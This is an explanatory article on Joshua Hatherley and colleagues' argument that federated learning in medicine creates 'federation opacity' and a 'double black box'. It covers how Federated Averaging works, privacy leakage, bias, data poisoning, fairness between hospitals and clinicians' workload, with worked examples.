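# Joshua Hatherley on federated learning and the double black box problem in medical AI

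## What is federated learning, and why do hospitals want it?

Federated learning trains one AI model across many sites, such as hospitals, without gathering their data in one place. Joshua Hatherley, Anders Søgaard, Angela Ballantyne and Ruben Pauwels have urged more caution about using it in medicine. Hatherley and Søgaard are at the University of Copenhagen's Center for the Philosophy of AI, Ballantyne is at the University of Otago in New Zealand, and Pauwels is in the dentistry department at Aarhus University. They argue that the technique leaves nobody able to inspect all the data behind a model, a condition they call federation opacity, and that its supporters have oversold several of its benefits. They made these arguments in a preprint of April 2025, *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI*, and in a revised article of March 2026 in the American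 Journal of Bioethics, *Federation Opacity and the Promise of Federated Learning in Healthcare*.

### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the technique for mobile phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted to train keyboard and photo software on what people type and photograph without uploading any of it. In the medical version, hospitals take the place of the phones. Each participating hospital is a node, and a central computer, the aggregation server, coordinates the nodes. The nodes and the server exchange the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers (often millions of them) that determine how it turns an input such as a chest x-ray into an output such as a probability of pneumonia.

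The server begins each round by choosing which nodes will take part, based on factors such as how much data they hold, how much computing power they have or how well they did in earlier rounds. It sends them the current model, and each node trains it on its own patients' records. The node runs the model on a batch of records, measures how far the outputs are from the recorded answers, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over one or more passes through the data. It then sends the server its update, meaning the change to the parameters, and keeps the records behind its own firewall. The server combines the updates into a new shared model and sends that out for the next round.

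The common starting point matters. McMahan and colleagues trained two models to read handwritten digits, each on its own set of 600 images. Averaging the models produced a bad model when they had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, the average did better on the full dataset than either model alone.

The usual rule for combining updates is Federated Averaging, which weights each node by its share of the records:

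$$\Delta = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here Δ_k is the change that node k proposes, n_k is the number of records it holds, n is the number held by all K nodes together, and Δ is the change the server makes to the shared model. (McMahan and colleagues write the rule as an average of whole models. Since every node starts the round from the same model, the result is the same.) Take a single parameter and three hospitals:

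| Hospital | Records | Weight | Proposed change | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 0.80 | +0.10 | +0.08 |
| B | 1,500 | 0.15 | +0.20 | +0.03 |
| C | 500 | 0.05 | −0.40 | −0.02 |
| Shared change | 10,000 | 1.00 | | +0.09 |

C proposed the largest change of the three hospitals, but the model it received had moved in the opposite direction. If each hospital's proposal had counted equally, the parameter would have fallen by about 0.03. Under Federated Averaging, it would have fallen only if C had proposed a cut of more than 2.2. Giving C so little weight is reasonable if its records are poor, but less so if it treats patients whom the other two seldom see. Researchers have since designed other rules, some to handle data heterogeneity, which means differences between nodes in patients, equipment and record-keeping.

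The hospitals in this example use horizontal federated learning, in which the nodes hold the same kinds of information about different patients. In vertical federated learning, the nodes hold different kinds of information about the same people, as a hospital and a health insurer might. The horizontal form is much more common. Of the 107 healthcare studies that Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) reviewed in *From Challenges and Pitfalls to Recommendations and Opportunities*, 94 used only the horizontal form and 3 explored the vertical one.

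### The promised benefits

The best-known statement of what medicine might gain is *The future of digital health with federated learning*, by Rieke, Hancox and colleagues (2020). Several of the seventeen authors worked for NVIDIA, Intel or Owkin, companies with a commercial stake in the technique. They started from the difficulty that a tumour detector needs scans covering the full range of anatomies and diseases, which no single hospital has. Pooling scans is hard because privacy law restricts it and hospitals that have paid to assemble a good dataset are reluctant to give it away. Removing names and birth dates often fails to protect patients, since someone could rebuild a person's face from a CT or MRI scan.

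Federated learning offers a way around this. Each hospital keeps its records, sets its own rules for access and can withdraw that access later. Because more hospitals can then join, the model learns from a larger and more varied group of patients, which should make it less dependent on the demographics and scanners of a few large centres. The benefit is even clearer for rare diseases, because one hospital may see too few cases to train a model. Rieke and colleagues looked forward to models that "yield unbiased decisions" and "are sensitive to rare diseases".

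The preprint also quotes stronger claims from Yoo and coauthors, who called federated learning "a structural solution" to privacy violations in medical machine learning, and from Ng and coauthors, who expected accurate results even for patients who are unusual at their own hospital. Some evidence supported the claims about performance. Rieke and colleagues cite an international project on mammograms in which federated models outperformed those trained at a single institution and generalized better to other institutions' images.

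### How much of it has reached patients

Federated learning has had very little clinical use so far. Li and colleagues reviewed 107 studies from the period up to May 2024, and 10 of them reported a deployment across real clinical sites. The other 97 were prototypes or simulations, and in 67 studies the researchers artificially split a dataset to imitate separate sites. Li and colleagues judged the vast majority of the methods unfit for clinical use.

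Reviews from the following two years describe progress from a low starting point. *A Systematic Review of Federated and Cloud Computing Approaches*, a December 2025 survey of 17 studies on mental health, found a few pilots on actual phones or other small devices and many evaluations done only in software testbeds. *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, from June 2026, covered 22 studies of heart disease. Nine used real data from several sites, and eight relied mainly on simulation. Six tested the model on a site or dataset not used in training, and only one tested it on data from a later period. *Federated learning in cancer imaging*, from October 2026, calls clinical deployment "increasingly feasible" but also describes a melanoma project whose experiments took several days each because the images were large and the sites' computers were unequal.

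Some of the obstacles are organizational. In *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth*, Peltonen and Chomutare (2026) drew lessons from three years of building a health data network across nine institutions in five Nordic and Baltic countries. They report heavy coordination work, gaps in understanding between disciplines, and partners who interpreted the same privacy risks differently.

Federated learning in medicine is therefore still mostly a research method at the end of 2026. This both supports and weakens the argument Hatherley and his coauthors make, because the benefits they question are largely forecasts, and so are many of the harms they fear.

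### Leaks and the price of stopping them

Some of the authors' doubts would remain even if someone could inspect every record in the federation. The most technical one concerns privacy. A node computes its update from patient records, so the update can contain information about them. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged this at the outset. They reasoned that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it and will generally contain much less. But they also noted that in a simple model with one input per word, the parameters that change can reveal exactly which words a person has typed. A decade later, the problem persists in far larger models. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a review from May 2026, reports that shared updates can expose large parts of the training data, and that the self-attention layers of language models are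 especially prone to leaking.

The trained model can also leak information about patients. Hatherley and colleagues point to membership inference attacks, which in their basic form test whether a particular person's record was in the training set. If a model was trained only on patients with a stigmatised disease, a positive result would reveal that the person has it. These attacks work best against nodes with little data, so small hospitals are at greater risk. Attackers without enough examples of their own can use a generative network to make synthetic ones.

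Engineers can protect the updates in several ways, but each has drawbacks. Homomorphic encryption lets the server add up updates that it cannot read, but *Putting the I in AML*, a 2026 review of AI in leukaemia, notes that it can slow training roughly fifteenfold. Multi-party computation splits the calculation so that no participant sees another's contribution, but it too needs more computing power than many healthcare organisations have. Differential privacy adds random noise so that no single record has much visible effect on the result. The noise tends to lower accuracy, and the preprint cites evidence that it can widen the performance gap between groups of patients. This tradeoff is sometimes worthwhile. The May 2026 review cites a breast cancer project that combined federated learning with differential privacy and complied with US health privacy rules. However, many researchers leave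 these protections out. Li and colleagues found measures to protect the updates in 41 of their 107 studies.

Hatherley and colleagues dispute the idea that federated learning's architecture solves the privacy problem by itself, and advocates of the technique largely agree. Rieke and colleagues conceded in 2020 that models can memorise information under some conditions, and they recommended further safeguards. None of this means that hospitals would protect patients better by sending the records themselves to an outside company.

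### Whose purpose the records serve

Even if engineers stopped every leak of patient data, a patient might still object to what the model is for. Hatherley and colleagues imagine James, who has a history of body dysmorphia and blames much of it on unattainable standards of beauty. He discovers that his health data is helping to train a model that rates the attractiveness of rhinoplasty patients on a ten-point scale, before and after surgery. He begins to fixate on his nose, and his self-esteem collapses after months of stability. When he contacts his doctor's office to revoke his consent to third-party data sharing, an administrator replies that the hospital never needed his consent, because federated learning involves no such sharing. James feels trapped and complicit in something he finds abhorrent.

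The administrator's reasoning would be legally wrong, at least in Europe. Kogut-Czarkowska and Shabani (2025), in *Federated networks and secondary uses of health data*, conclude that federated training on personal data falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Whoever decides the purpose of the training needs a legal basis for it, even if they never see a record. A single consent from the patient may not cover all the steps that different organisations carry out. But consent is only one possible basis, and the GDPR has separate provisions for scientific research under safeguards. A hospital might therefore be entitled to use James's records without asking him, but not merely because they stayed in the building.

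Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *The Continuity Trap in Data Science Health Research*, make the same distinction between whether data is transferred, which local storage resolves, and what the data is used for, which it doesn't. Their example, a model trained across five hospitals to predict deterioration from sepsis, is more ordinary than James's. Because the records came from routine care, they would ask the network to justify the training explicitly and would forbid outside commercial use without a new review. Bak, Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues (2026), in *Does Swarm Learning Solve Federation Opacity?*, a commentary on the journal article, also argue that federated projects still need a justification such as patient consent.

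In the preprint's real-life example, Britain's National Health Service shared 1.6 million medical records from the Royal Free hospital trust in London with Google's DeepMind for an app to detect kidney disease. Elizabeth Denham, then the UK's Information Commissioner, objected that patients "would not have reasonably expected" such a use. Unlike a federated project, this one gave DeepMind the actual records. But Denham's test of what patients would reasonably expect still applies to federated learning, because patients can be just as surprised by a use of their data inside the hospital as by one outside it. Hatherley and colleagues worry that such surprises would make people less willing to confide in their doctors.

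They also give the best reply to their own worry. Asking every patient takes time and money, is sometimes impractical, and can skew a study towards the kind of people who say yes. When researchers explain these trade-offs, many patients accept less control over their data in return for research that benefits the public and is fairly accessible. Some ethicists, including Ballantyne, add that people who benefit from past medical research have some obligation to contribute to future research, which could weaken the case for requiring consent when the risk is low, privacy is secure and the work serves the public interest. A sepsis model might well meet those conditions, but a beauty score for noses seems unlikely to, so James's complaint mostly stands.

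### Bias that more hospitals cannot remove

Rieke and colleagues expected federated models to be less biased because they would learn from more kinds of patients. This can help when a model performs badly on a group because the training data included few of its members. But much bias comes from the care itself and from what staff write down. Hatherley and colleagues note that patients with low health literacy are less likely to use online portals or report their own outcomes, so their records have gaps. They also cite research showing that Black patients tend to receive weaker pain relief than White patients who rate their pain about the same.

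Federated Averaging cannot correct an error that all the nodes share. If a common habit of under-treating pain pushes every hospital's update 0.05 too high, the combined update will also be 0.05 too high, however many hospitals take part, because the weights add up to one. Pooling all the records in one database would not fix this either, so it is an objection to the promise of unbiased decisions more than to federated learning itself. Researchers could look for the problem by reporting how well a model performs for different groups of patients, but *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* found no explicit report of a formal analysis of that kind in any of its 22 studies.

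## What is the double black box problem, and is the second box new?

The bias from under-treated pain would get into a model wherever the hospitals kept their records. Hatherley and his coauthors also argue that federated learning in particular combines two kinds of ignorance, one about how the model works and one about the data behind it.

### A risk of 73 percent

In the preprint, Hatherley and colleagues imagine a doctor whose hospital belongs to a federation that has trained a model to predict breast cancer. The doctor enters a patient's data, and the model outputs a 73 percent likelihood that the patient will develop the disease within five years. The patient asks how the model arrived at this figure, and the doctor cannot say for sure. This is an example of inference opacity, which means that people cannot tell why a model gives a particular output for a given input.

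In the horizontal form of federated learning, every node receives the whole model, so technical staff at the doctor's hospital could print out all the parameters and repeat the calculation that led to 73 percent, but they still wouldn't understand it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) attributes this inference opacity to size, since a model with millions of parameters far exceeds what a person can hold in short-term memory. Ordinary deep learning has the same problem, and the preprint acknowledges that federated learning adds nothing new here.

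Federated learning does add federation opacity, which means that no one can access, analyse or curate the whole body of data behind a federated model. Each hospital can examine and correct its own records but not those of the other hospitals, and the developers cannot examine any. Expertise doesn't help without access to the records. This opacity is also deliberate, whereas nobody set out to make neural networks hard to understand. According to Bak and colleagues, the journal article describes this opacity as the main selling point of federated learning for healthcare organisations, because it helps them overcome data protection obstacles.

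The double black box problem, as the preprint defines it, occurs when two conditions hold together:

1. Stakeholders cannot understand the reasoning that leads a model to its outputs (inference opacity).
2. Stakeholders cannot access, analyse or curate the data that trained the model (federation opacity).

Anders Søgaard, one of the paper's four authors, had earlier named another condition, training opacity, which can sound like federation opacity. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring explain that a model has training opacity when experts cannot say how the training data produced its parameters. Learning algorithms are so sensitive to small changes in the data, including the order of the records, that nobody can predict the final model from the data.

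Training opacity and federation opacity can each occur without the other. A hospital that trains a neural network on its own scans can inspect every scan and still not know why a given parameter ended up at 0.3. If three hospitals federate to calculate the share of their patients who return within thirty days, the calculation is easy to explain because it is a weighted average, but no one can check whether all three counted returning patients in the same way. Full access to the records would end federation opacity but not training opacity.

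### Three explanations for one update

In the earlier example of Federated Averaging, the two larger hospitals outvoted hospital C, and its unusual update shows why access matters. The server would receive the same update in each of three cases, which call for different responses. If C treats a group of patients whom the others seldom see, the developers should consider giving it more weight. If its staff labelled their scans badly, they should label them again. If someone corrupted C's data or its update in a poisoning attack, the developers should exclude it.

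If all the records were in one database, the developers could open C's files, compare them with those from A and B, and ask a specialist to relabel a sample. In a federation they can only ask the staff at C, who can describe their patients but may not realise that their labels are unusual, because they have never seen anyone else's. If the attacker works at C, the reply may be worthless.

Some privacy protections make this harder still. When engineers encrypt the updates so that the server can read only their sum, the developers see the combined change but can't tell that C's update differed from the others.

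### Testing the argument

Put in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When a medical model makes errors, people can look for the cause in the model's reasoning or in the data it learned from.
2. Nobody can follow the reasoning of a deep learning model.
3. The developers of a centrally trained model can examine and correct all of its data.
4. In a federation, each hospital can examine only its own data, and the developers can examine none.
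5. So nobody can examine all the data behind a federated model.
6. So people who investigate a federated deep learning model lack a full view of both the reasoning and the data, while the developers of a centrally trained one lack only the first.

The second step limits the argument to opaque models. Hospitals could use federated learning to train a short risk score with only a few weights, which a doctor could read. That score would have federation opacity but no double black box problem. It might be less accurate than an opaque model, since transparent models sometimes perform worse on complex tasks.

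The comparison in steps 3 and 4 looks very different depending on who is asking:

| Role | Data they can examine behind a centrally trained model | Data they can examine behind a federated model |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Usually none | Usually none, or some records at their own hospital |
| Contributing hospital | Its own records | Its own records |
| Developer | All of it | None |
| Outside auditor | All of it, if the developer agrees | One hospital's records at a time, if each hospital agrees |

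Little changes for the doctor with the 73 percent prediction, since clinicians rarely see the training data of centrally trained models either. The doctor can no longer rely on someone else having looked at all of the data, but this matters only if the developers of central models do look. The developers lose the most. The auditor's case shows that the "cannot" in step 5 is partly a matter of rules. Federated Averaging does not stop a trusted person from visiting every hospital in turn to inspect its data, although privacy law or the hospitals' own policies might.

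The preprint's definition also blurs an important distinction between records that no one can see and records that only some stakeholders can see. No stakeholder can see every record, but each hospital can see its own, so federation opacity is partial. A hospital can still find a fault that shows up within its own records, such as a batch of scans with the wrong dates. It is much harder to find faults that show up only when hospitals' records are compared, such as two hospitals giving the same kind of shadow different labels.

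The preprint goes too far, then, when it says that studies of federated learning in healthcare cannot provide any information about their training data. Hospitals can publish patient totals by age, sex and diagnosis, though even totals carry some risk. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, a 2026 guide, warns that shared summary statistics from genetic studies can leak individual counts. Sites can reduce the risk by removing low-frequency samples, but those are often the samples that someone checking for diversity would most want to count.

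### How attackers can learn what developers cannot

Two of the preprint's claims seem to conflict. When discussing privacy, Hatherley and colleagues warn that attackers can extract patient information from a federated model. When discussing explanations, they write that federated learning "by design prevents us from making inferences about these datasets".

The conflict is partly between what a system permits and what a skilled person can do to it. The developers have no authorised way to query the hospitals' records, but attackers act without authorisation. Attackers and developers also tend to want different information. A developer would learn almost nothing about how well hospital C labelled its scans from finding out that one woman's record was in the training set.

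Even so, federated learning alone does not "guarantee" that nobody can make such inferences, as the preprint says the design is meant to do. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Diagnosis in the Internet of Medical Things*, a 2026 survey, says that unless a project specifies details such as the threats it must withstand, the word "federated" describes "topology rather than an assurance property", meaning how the computers connect and not how safe the data is.

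Some leaked information would even interest an honest developer. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* recommends that, before writing any code, project leaders list what someone could infer from the updates. Its examples include clinical outcomes and how common certain gene variants are. These are facts about groups of patients, which a developer needs to check for diversity.

The two claims can both be true, but each weakens the other. Leaks reduce federation opacity for anyone willing to exploit them, so engineers who seal the leaks make that opacity more complete. A developer could in theory audit the data by attacking the network, but that would break the promise on which the hospitals joined and would be an unreliable way to check labels.

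### Explaining an output by past patients

Federation opacity also limits how people can explain a model's outputs. A doctor might justify a diagnosis by pointing to something on the patient's scan, or by comparing the patient with earlier patients who had the same disease. Training data attribution, the AI counterpart of that comparison, explains an output by identifying the training examples that most influenced it.

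The most direct way to measure a record's influence is to train the model without it, train it again with it, and compare. *LIA* (2022), a paper on judging data quality in federated learning, defines influence in this way:

$$I(z, Z) = \hat{R}(Z) - \hat{R}(Z \cup \{z\})$$

Here Z is a set of records, z is one more record, and R̂ is the lowest error the model can reach on a given set. If adding the record cuts the error from 0.120 to 0.118, its influence is +0.002, which means the record helped. To explain a single output, researchers could instead measure how much the patient's 73 percent changes when they leave a record out. Doing this for each of 10,000 records would mean retraining the model 10,000 times. The methods the preprint lists, such as influence functions, estimate the effect without all this retraining, but someone still has to run the calculations on the records.

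In a federation, the developers cannot run those calculations because they don't hold the records. A hospital could run them on its own data and send back the scores, but it generally couldn't show the doctor a stranger's file. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that "you cannot have it both ways", because attribution depends on tracing outputs back to the training data, which the design prevents.

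They are largely right about individual records, but researchers can still attribute influence to whole nodes. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Individual Clients in Federated Learning*, Xue, Niu and colleagues (2020) developed a way to estimate each participant's effect on the shared parameters without retraining the model or revealing anyone's private data. Their estimates came close to the true influence in tests on synthetic data and on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, and they also used the method to debug a model. Handwriting is very different from hospital records, but if the method carried over, it could show how strongly C had pulled against A and B, though not which of C's patients were responsible or whether their labels were correct.

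The loss to hospitals is also easy to overrate. *LIA* notes that influence functions are not widely used anywhere in machine learning, mainly because they take so much computing. They may also be unstable, since the final model depends on the order of the records. Reshuffling the same data could change which patients appear most influential.

### What the doctor can still explain

Explanations based on input features remain possible because they mainly require the model and the patient's own data, and the doctor's hospital has both. One common method, Shapley additive explanations (SHAP), divides the gap between a patient's prediction and the average prediction among the features. If the patient's predicted risk were 73 percent and the average were 13 percent, SHAP might assign 35 of the 60 percentage points between them to family history, 15 to breast density and 10 to age. For images, a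 saliency map highlights the areas that most influenced the output. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring cite a study in which radiologists' accuracy in identifying lung lesions was 4.7 percentage points higher with saliency maps than with an AI system's output alone.

These methods only approximate the model's reasoning, and they do not fully make up for the missing data. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring acknowledge research suggesting that the methods can fail to reveal a spurious correlation, as when a model has learned to recognise one hospital's scanner instead of a tumour. They recommend supplementing the explanations with other information, including details of the training data. Federation opacity limits access to those details, which is a good reason to treat the two kinds of opacity as a joint problem. When a model is trained centrally, people who cannot follow its reasoning can still search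 its data for the scanner problem. In a federation, each hospital would see only its own scans, and the pattern might not be visible in any one set.

### From the preprint to the journal article

The observation behind federation opacity predates both versions of the argument. Bak and colleagues point out that some of them made it in a 2024 commentary in Nature Machine Intelligence, where they noted that "each node sees only its own data" and connected this to unfair contributions, poisoning and the difficulty of detecting bias. The preprint cites that commentary. Its own contribution was to name the condition, pair it with inference opacity and trace a longer list of problems to it.

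Hatherley and colleagues published the journal article about ten months after the preprint, and the American Journal of Bioethics later ran it in the same issue as the commentaries. The preprint used the phrase "double black box" in its title and abstract, but the article uses it in neither. The article puts federation opacity first and describes it in nearly the same words the preprint used for the second condition of the double black box problem.

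The abstracts also make different claims. In the preprint, the authors connect federation opacity to six areas: security, performance, bias, explainability, accountability and fairness. In the journal article's abstract, they say that federation opacity presents distinctive challenges for accountability and for fairness between institutions, and that it makes federated models especially vulnerable to data poisoning. They also argue that the expected benefits of federated learning may be exaggerated, misleading or incomplete, "often due to the problem of federation opacity". The preprint discusses many of these doubtful benefits before introducing federation opacity.

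This emphasis is better because inference opacity affects deep learning in general and so doesn't distinguish federated learning. The harms in the new abstract all arise when someone needs to compare hospitals to judge what each contributed, find the source of an error or spot a corrupted update. In a centrally trained system, the developers would make these comparisons, and they lose the most access when hospitals keep their records to themselves.

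## What does hidden training data cost hospitals, clinicians and patients?

When developers cannot compare hospitals' records, they may miss faults that then affect hospitals, doctors and patients. Hatherley and colleagues describe many such problems in the preprint. Experiments support some of them, mostly those that involve uneven data or corrupted updates. For others, such as untraceable errors and overworked doctors, the authors rely on imagined cases and plausible reasoning.

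### Tracing a fault to one hospital

In one imagined case, a hospital contributes poor data to a federation. The shared model learns a spurious association from it, and several patients receive the wrong treatment. Because the server has never had access to the data, the developers struggle to work out which hospital was responsible, so nobody can hold it to account or deter others from being careless. According to the preprint, the developers may also have to redesign the whole model and withdraw it from every site, which could disrupt patients' care.

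The simplest remedy is to keep a log. *Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Diabetes Prediction in Heterogeneous Health Care Systems*, a January 2026 paper, describes using a blockchain, a tamper-resistant shared ledger, to record which institutions influenced each round of training. But Bak and colleagues point out that knowing a hospital sent an update does not show how good the data behind it was. And if every hospital took part in all of a hundred rounds, the log could not rule any of them out as the source of a problem.

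Developers could learn more by retraining the model without one hospital at a time and checking whether the error disappears. This takes three extra training runs with three hospitals, but would be slow with fifty. It could also fail if two hospitals had the same fault, since removing either one would leave the other. The method of Xue and colleagues avoids the retraining, but it can also only suggest that hospital C is the source, so someone still has to open C's files to find out what went wrong.

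The hospitals should settle in their agreement who that person will be. *A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance* (2026), written for academic medical centres by staff at Oregon Health & Science University and the chipmaker NVIDIA, lists a lack of shared accountability between partner institutions among the gaps in current practice. If an agreement let an outside investigator inspect a suspected hospital's records, much of the problem in the imagined case would be manageable. Without that right, the investigator might be unable to confirm even a correct suspicion.

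### Free riders and double payment

Hospitals may also treat one another unfairly. A free rider benefits from the shared model while contributing little or sending poor data, and the others may not notice. Hatherley and colleagues also worry that a hospital could contribute data and then be charged to use the finished model. This second problem has little to do with federation opacity, because the charge depends on the contract, and a hospital that had handed its records to a company could be charged too.

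The usual answer to free riding is to measure contributions and reward them, but the result depends heavily on the measure. In the earlier example, hospital C holds 500 of the 10,000 records, so it contributes 5 percent by volume. Suppose C's records raise the model's accuracy from 70 to 90 percent for a group that makes up 5 percent of patients, and change nothing for anyone else. Overall accuracy then rises by only one percentage point, so C still looks like a minor partner despite the large benefit to those patients. Volume is also easy to misreport, because the server cannot see the records to count them. If C claimed 5,000 records instead of 500, its weight under Federated Averaging would rise from 5 percent to about 34 percent.

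Bak and colleagues conclude that people have to decide what counts as a valuable contribution before any software can track it. Rewards can also harm patients who had no say in them. Hatherley and colleagues point out that a hospital's patients would suffer if the federation gave the hospital a worse model because it contributed too little. Researchers have given these problems little attention. Li and colleagues found that only 3 of the 107 studies they reviewed discussed fairness or incentives, and only one examined both in detail.

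### When one hospital stands out

Hospitals' data can differ for innocent reasons. Dentists alone use more than 100 models of CT scanner, according to the preprint, and their images differ in contrast, noise and sharpness. One hospital may have a first-year resident label its scans, while another has several experienced people agree on each label. Li and colleagues give the example of diabetes, which hospitals may diagnose with different glucose tests and cut-offs. Two hospitals could record different diagnoses for the same patient.

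Experiments have shown that such differences can damage a federated model's performance. They can also leave the model working badly at a hospital whose data is unusual, because the other hospitals' updates outweigh its own. One remedy is to give more weight to hospitals where the model is doing badly. In a simplified version, the server calculates each hospital's weight as

$$w_k = \frac{n_k F_k^{\,q}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} n_j F_j^{\,q}}$$

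Here n_k is the number of records at hospital k, F_k is the model's average error on them, and q sets how strongly the server favours hospitals with high error. Setting q to zero gives ordinary Federated Averaging. Suppose the error is 0.2 at hospitals A and B but 0.8 at C, and the hospitals propose the same changes as before (+0.10, +0.20 and −0.40):

| q | Weight of hospital C | Change to the shared parameter |
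|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | +0.09 |
| 1 | 0.17 | +0.03 |
| 2 | 0.46 | −0.12 |

When q is 2, the parameter moves in the direction C proposed, even though the other hospitals hold 95 percent of the records. The model may serve C's patients better and those at A and B worse. Hatherley and colleagues warn that this could become "leveling down", in which the federation makes its hospitals more equal by lowering results at the better-served ones. A large gain at C might justify some loss at A and B. But if C gains nothing, the federation has become more equal only by harming patients at A and B.

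Security measures can conflict with fairness. In experiments that the preprint cites, poisoning attacks that altered updates did more damage than those that corrupted records. To limit the harm, the server can use robust aggregation, which discounts or discards updates that differ greatly from the rest. But *Can private machine learning be fair*, a 2025 paper, points out that this removes the same unusual updates that fairness methods try to strengthen. Its experiments showed that common robust methods can make a model less fair.

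Federation opacity makes this conflict hard to resolve, because developers who can't see the records often can't tell whether C's unusual update comes from neglected patients or from an attack. This is one of the strongest arguments against federated learning, because the harm appears in experiments and follows directly from developers' lack of access to the data.

It is less clear how often attacks would happen. *A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance* describes a malicious insider at an academic medical centre as unlikely and federations with outside partners as the greater concern. It also notes that a well-designed system can limit the damage from a compromised node. Verifying each node's identity before accepting its update is a basic precaution that would stop an impostor but not a dishonest member. According to a review cited in the preprint, few studies have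 required it.

Hospitals can also check their own data before training. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* suggests agreeing on data quality checks in advance, having each site report how it converted its records to a common format, and validating the model at each site. Only 2 of the 107 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed checked the quality or integrity of their data, and one of those removed impossible values such as negative heart rates. That check would not catch a resident's plausible but mistaken labels. To find those, a federation could ask staff at every hospital to label the same set of public scans and compare the answers. No patient records would have to move, but the comparison would cover only the kinds of cases in the public set.

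### Looking for bias from a distance

A model can perform equally well at every hospital and still perform worse for some groups of patients. *FairFedMed* (2025), a benchmark for medical imaging, distinguishes site fairness (similar performance across institutions) from group fairness (similar performance across groups defined by characteristics such as race or gender). Suppose two hospitals each have 900 patients from a majority group and 100 from a minority group. If the model is right for 92 percent of the majority and 72 percent of the minority, its accuracy is 90 percent at both hospitals, so comparing their overall accuracy would not reveal the gap between the groups.

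Hatherley and colleagues argue that federation opacity prevents developers from directly finding or correcting biases in the hospitals' data. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (2026) describes a related difficulty in auditing a model for group fairness, which requires knowing how outcomes differ between protected groups. Hospitals cannot simply pool that information without breaching privacy constraints.

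The auditors may not need to pool the records, however. Suppose they want to know what share of sick patients from a minority group the model detects. Hospital A reports 40 out of 50, B reports 12 out of 20, and C reports 3 out of 10. The total is 55 out of 80, or 69 percent, which the auditors can compare with the figure for other patients. Encryption could hide each hospital's count and reveal only the total, which protects C's ten patients but also hides how badly the model does at C. The audit also depends on the hospitals' diagnoses. If C's doctors often miss the disease in this group, the patients they miss will not be counted among the sick, and the model will look better than it is.

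Small numbers are a further obstacle. In *HIV-PrivFed*, Rahman, Adarbah and colleagues (2026) audited a model that predicts which people should have priority for HIV testing. They used a study of 4,716 men who have sex with men in 13 European cities and treated each city as a node. The federated model scored 0.607 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, while models trained on a single city's data scored 0.565. The results for individual cities were highly uncertain. About 10.5 percent of the men were HIV-positive, an average of 38 per city. If the researchers had set aside a fifth of the men to test the model, each city would have had about eight positive cases on average.

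The same study shows that privacy protection can cancel the benefit of joining a federation. Rahman and colleagues added differential privacy and measured its strength by epsilon, where lower values mean stronger protection. When epsilon was too high to give a meaningful guarantee, the model scored between 0.629 and 0.650. The score fell to 0.553 at an epsilon of 8 and to 0.524 at 4, both below the score for cities training alone. The dataset was small and the prediction task was hard, so larger hospitals might lose less.

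### What federated studies do report

*HIV-PrivFed*, a published study, is a limited counterexample to the preprint's claim that federated projects "do not – and cannot" describe their training data. It reports the number of participants, the number of cities and the share of men with HIV, but the researchers were simulating a federation with a dataset they already held.

Of the 107 studies Li and colleagues examined, 17 gave details of the training, validation or test data at each site, and 12 explained how they had standardised their data. Li and colleagues also found that projects often shared sample sizes and distributions without protection, especially when they used methods based on Federated Averaging, which requires hospitals to share at least their record counts.

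Ninety of the 107 studies left out the site-by-site details. Because real deployments were so rare, at least 80 of those 90 were prototypes or simulations, and many used a dataset that the researchers could have described in full. Most of these omissions therefore come from poor reporting rather than an inability to report, and journals could fix that by requiring a table of patients and results for each site. *Multimodal medical diagnosis*, a review of AI for clinics with few resources, similarly calls for federated evaluations that measure differences between sites and demographic groups as well as overall accuracy.

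The preprint also argues that developers have no way to add records of rare diseases or underrepresented patients. They cannot do so directly, but they can recruit another hospital that treats such patients, if it is willing to publish its totals.

### More work for doctors

Developers of medical AI have often used public datasets, which they paid online workers with medical knowledge to label. Hatherley and colleagues expect that federations will rarely be able to do this, because the records have to stay inside the hospital. They think doctors will have to clean and label the data, on top of the clerical work that already contributes to burnout. Federated Averaging could make this worse, since a hospital that labels more records gains more influence over the model. Managers might then push doctors to spend time on data instead of patients.

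Ng and coauthors had predicted the opposite. They suggested that radiologists at quiet hospitals could label scans while colleagues elsewhere were busy, because hospitals have peak seasons at different times. Hatherley and colleagues reply that few clinicians anywhere have time to spare. A radiologist at one hospital also cannot label another's scans, so the busy hospital's data would remain unlabelled.

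Neither side measured doctors' hours. Li and colleagues report that clinical data managers typically export and convert the records, and may lack the budget and training to do it. Peltonen and Chomutare reported coordination work, which is a different burden from labelling. Standard record formats and automatic conversion could reduce the clerical work. Labelling, such as deciding whether a shadow is a tumour, still takes expertise, though a hospital could hire people to do it on site.

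### One model or many

Hatherley and colleagues also warn that an error in a federated model could harm patients on a huge scale. In their example, 50 hospitals on four continents use the same system, and a fault could be catastrophic for patients and even for diplomatic relations. A centrally trained model sold to 50 hospitals would carry the same risk. A shared model also has an advantage, because a fault that affects one in 10,000 patients might go unnoticed for years at a small clinic but appear quickly across a large network.

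The alternative is to let each hospital's copy develop separately. In *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2022), Hatherley and the Monash University philosopher Robert Sparrow examined medical AI that keeps learning after hospitals start using it. They distinguished diachronic evolution, in which a system changes over time, from synchronic variation, in which copies at different sites come to differ. If two hospitals start with the same model and each trains it on data from local patients, the copies may eventually give different answers for the same input. A regulator would then have to monitor every copy, and patients at one hospital might get a much worse system than patients at another.

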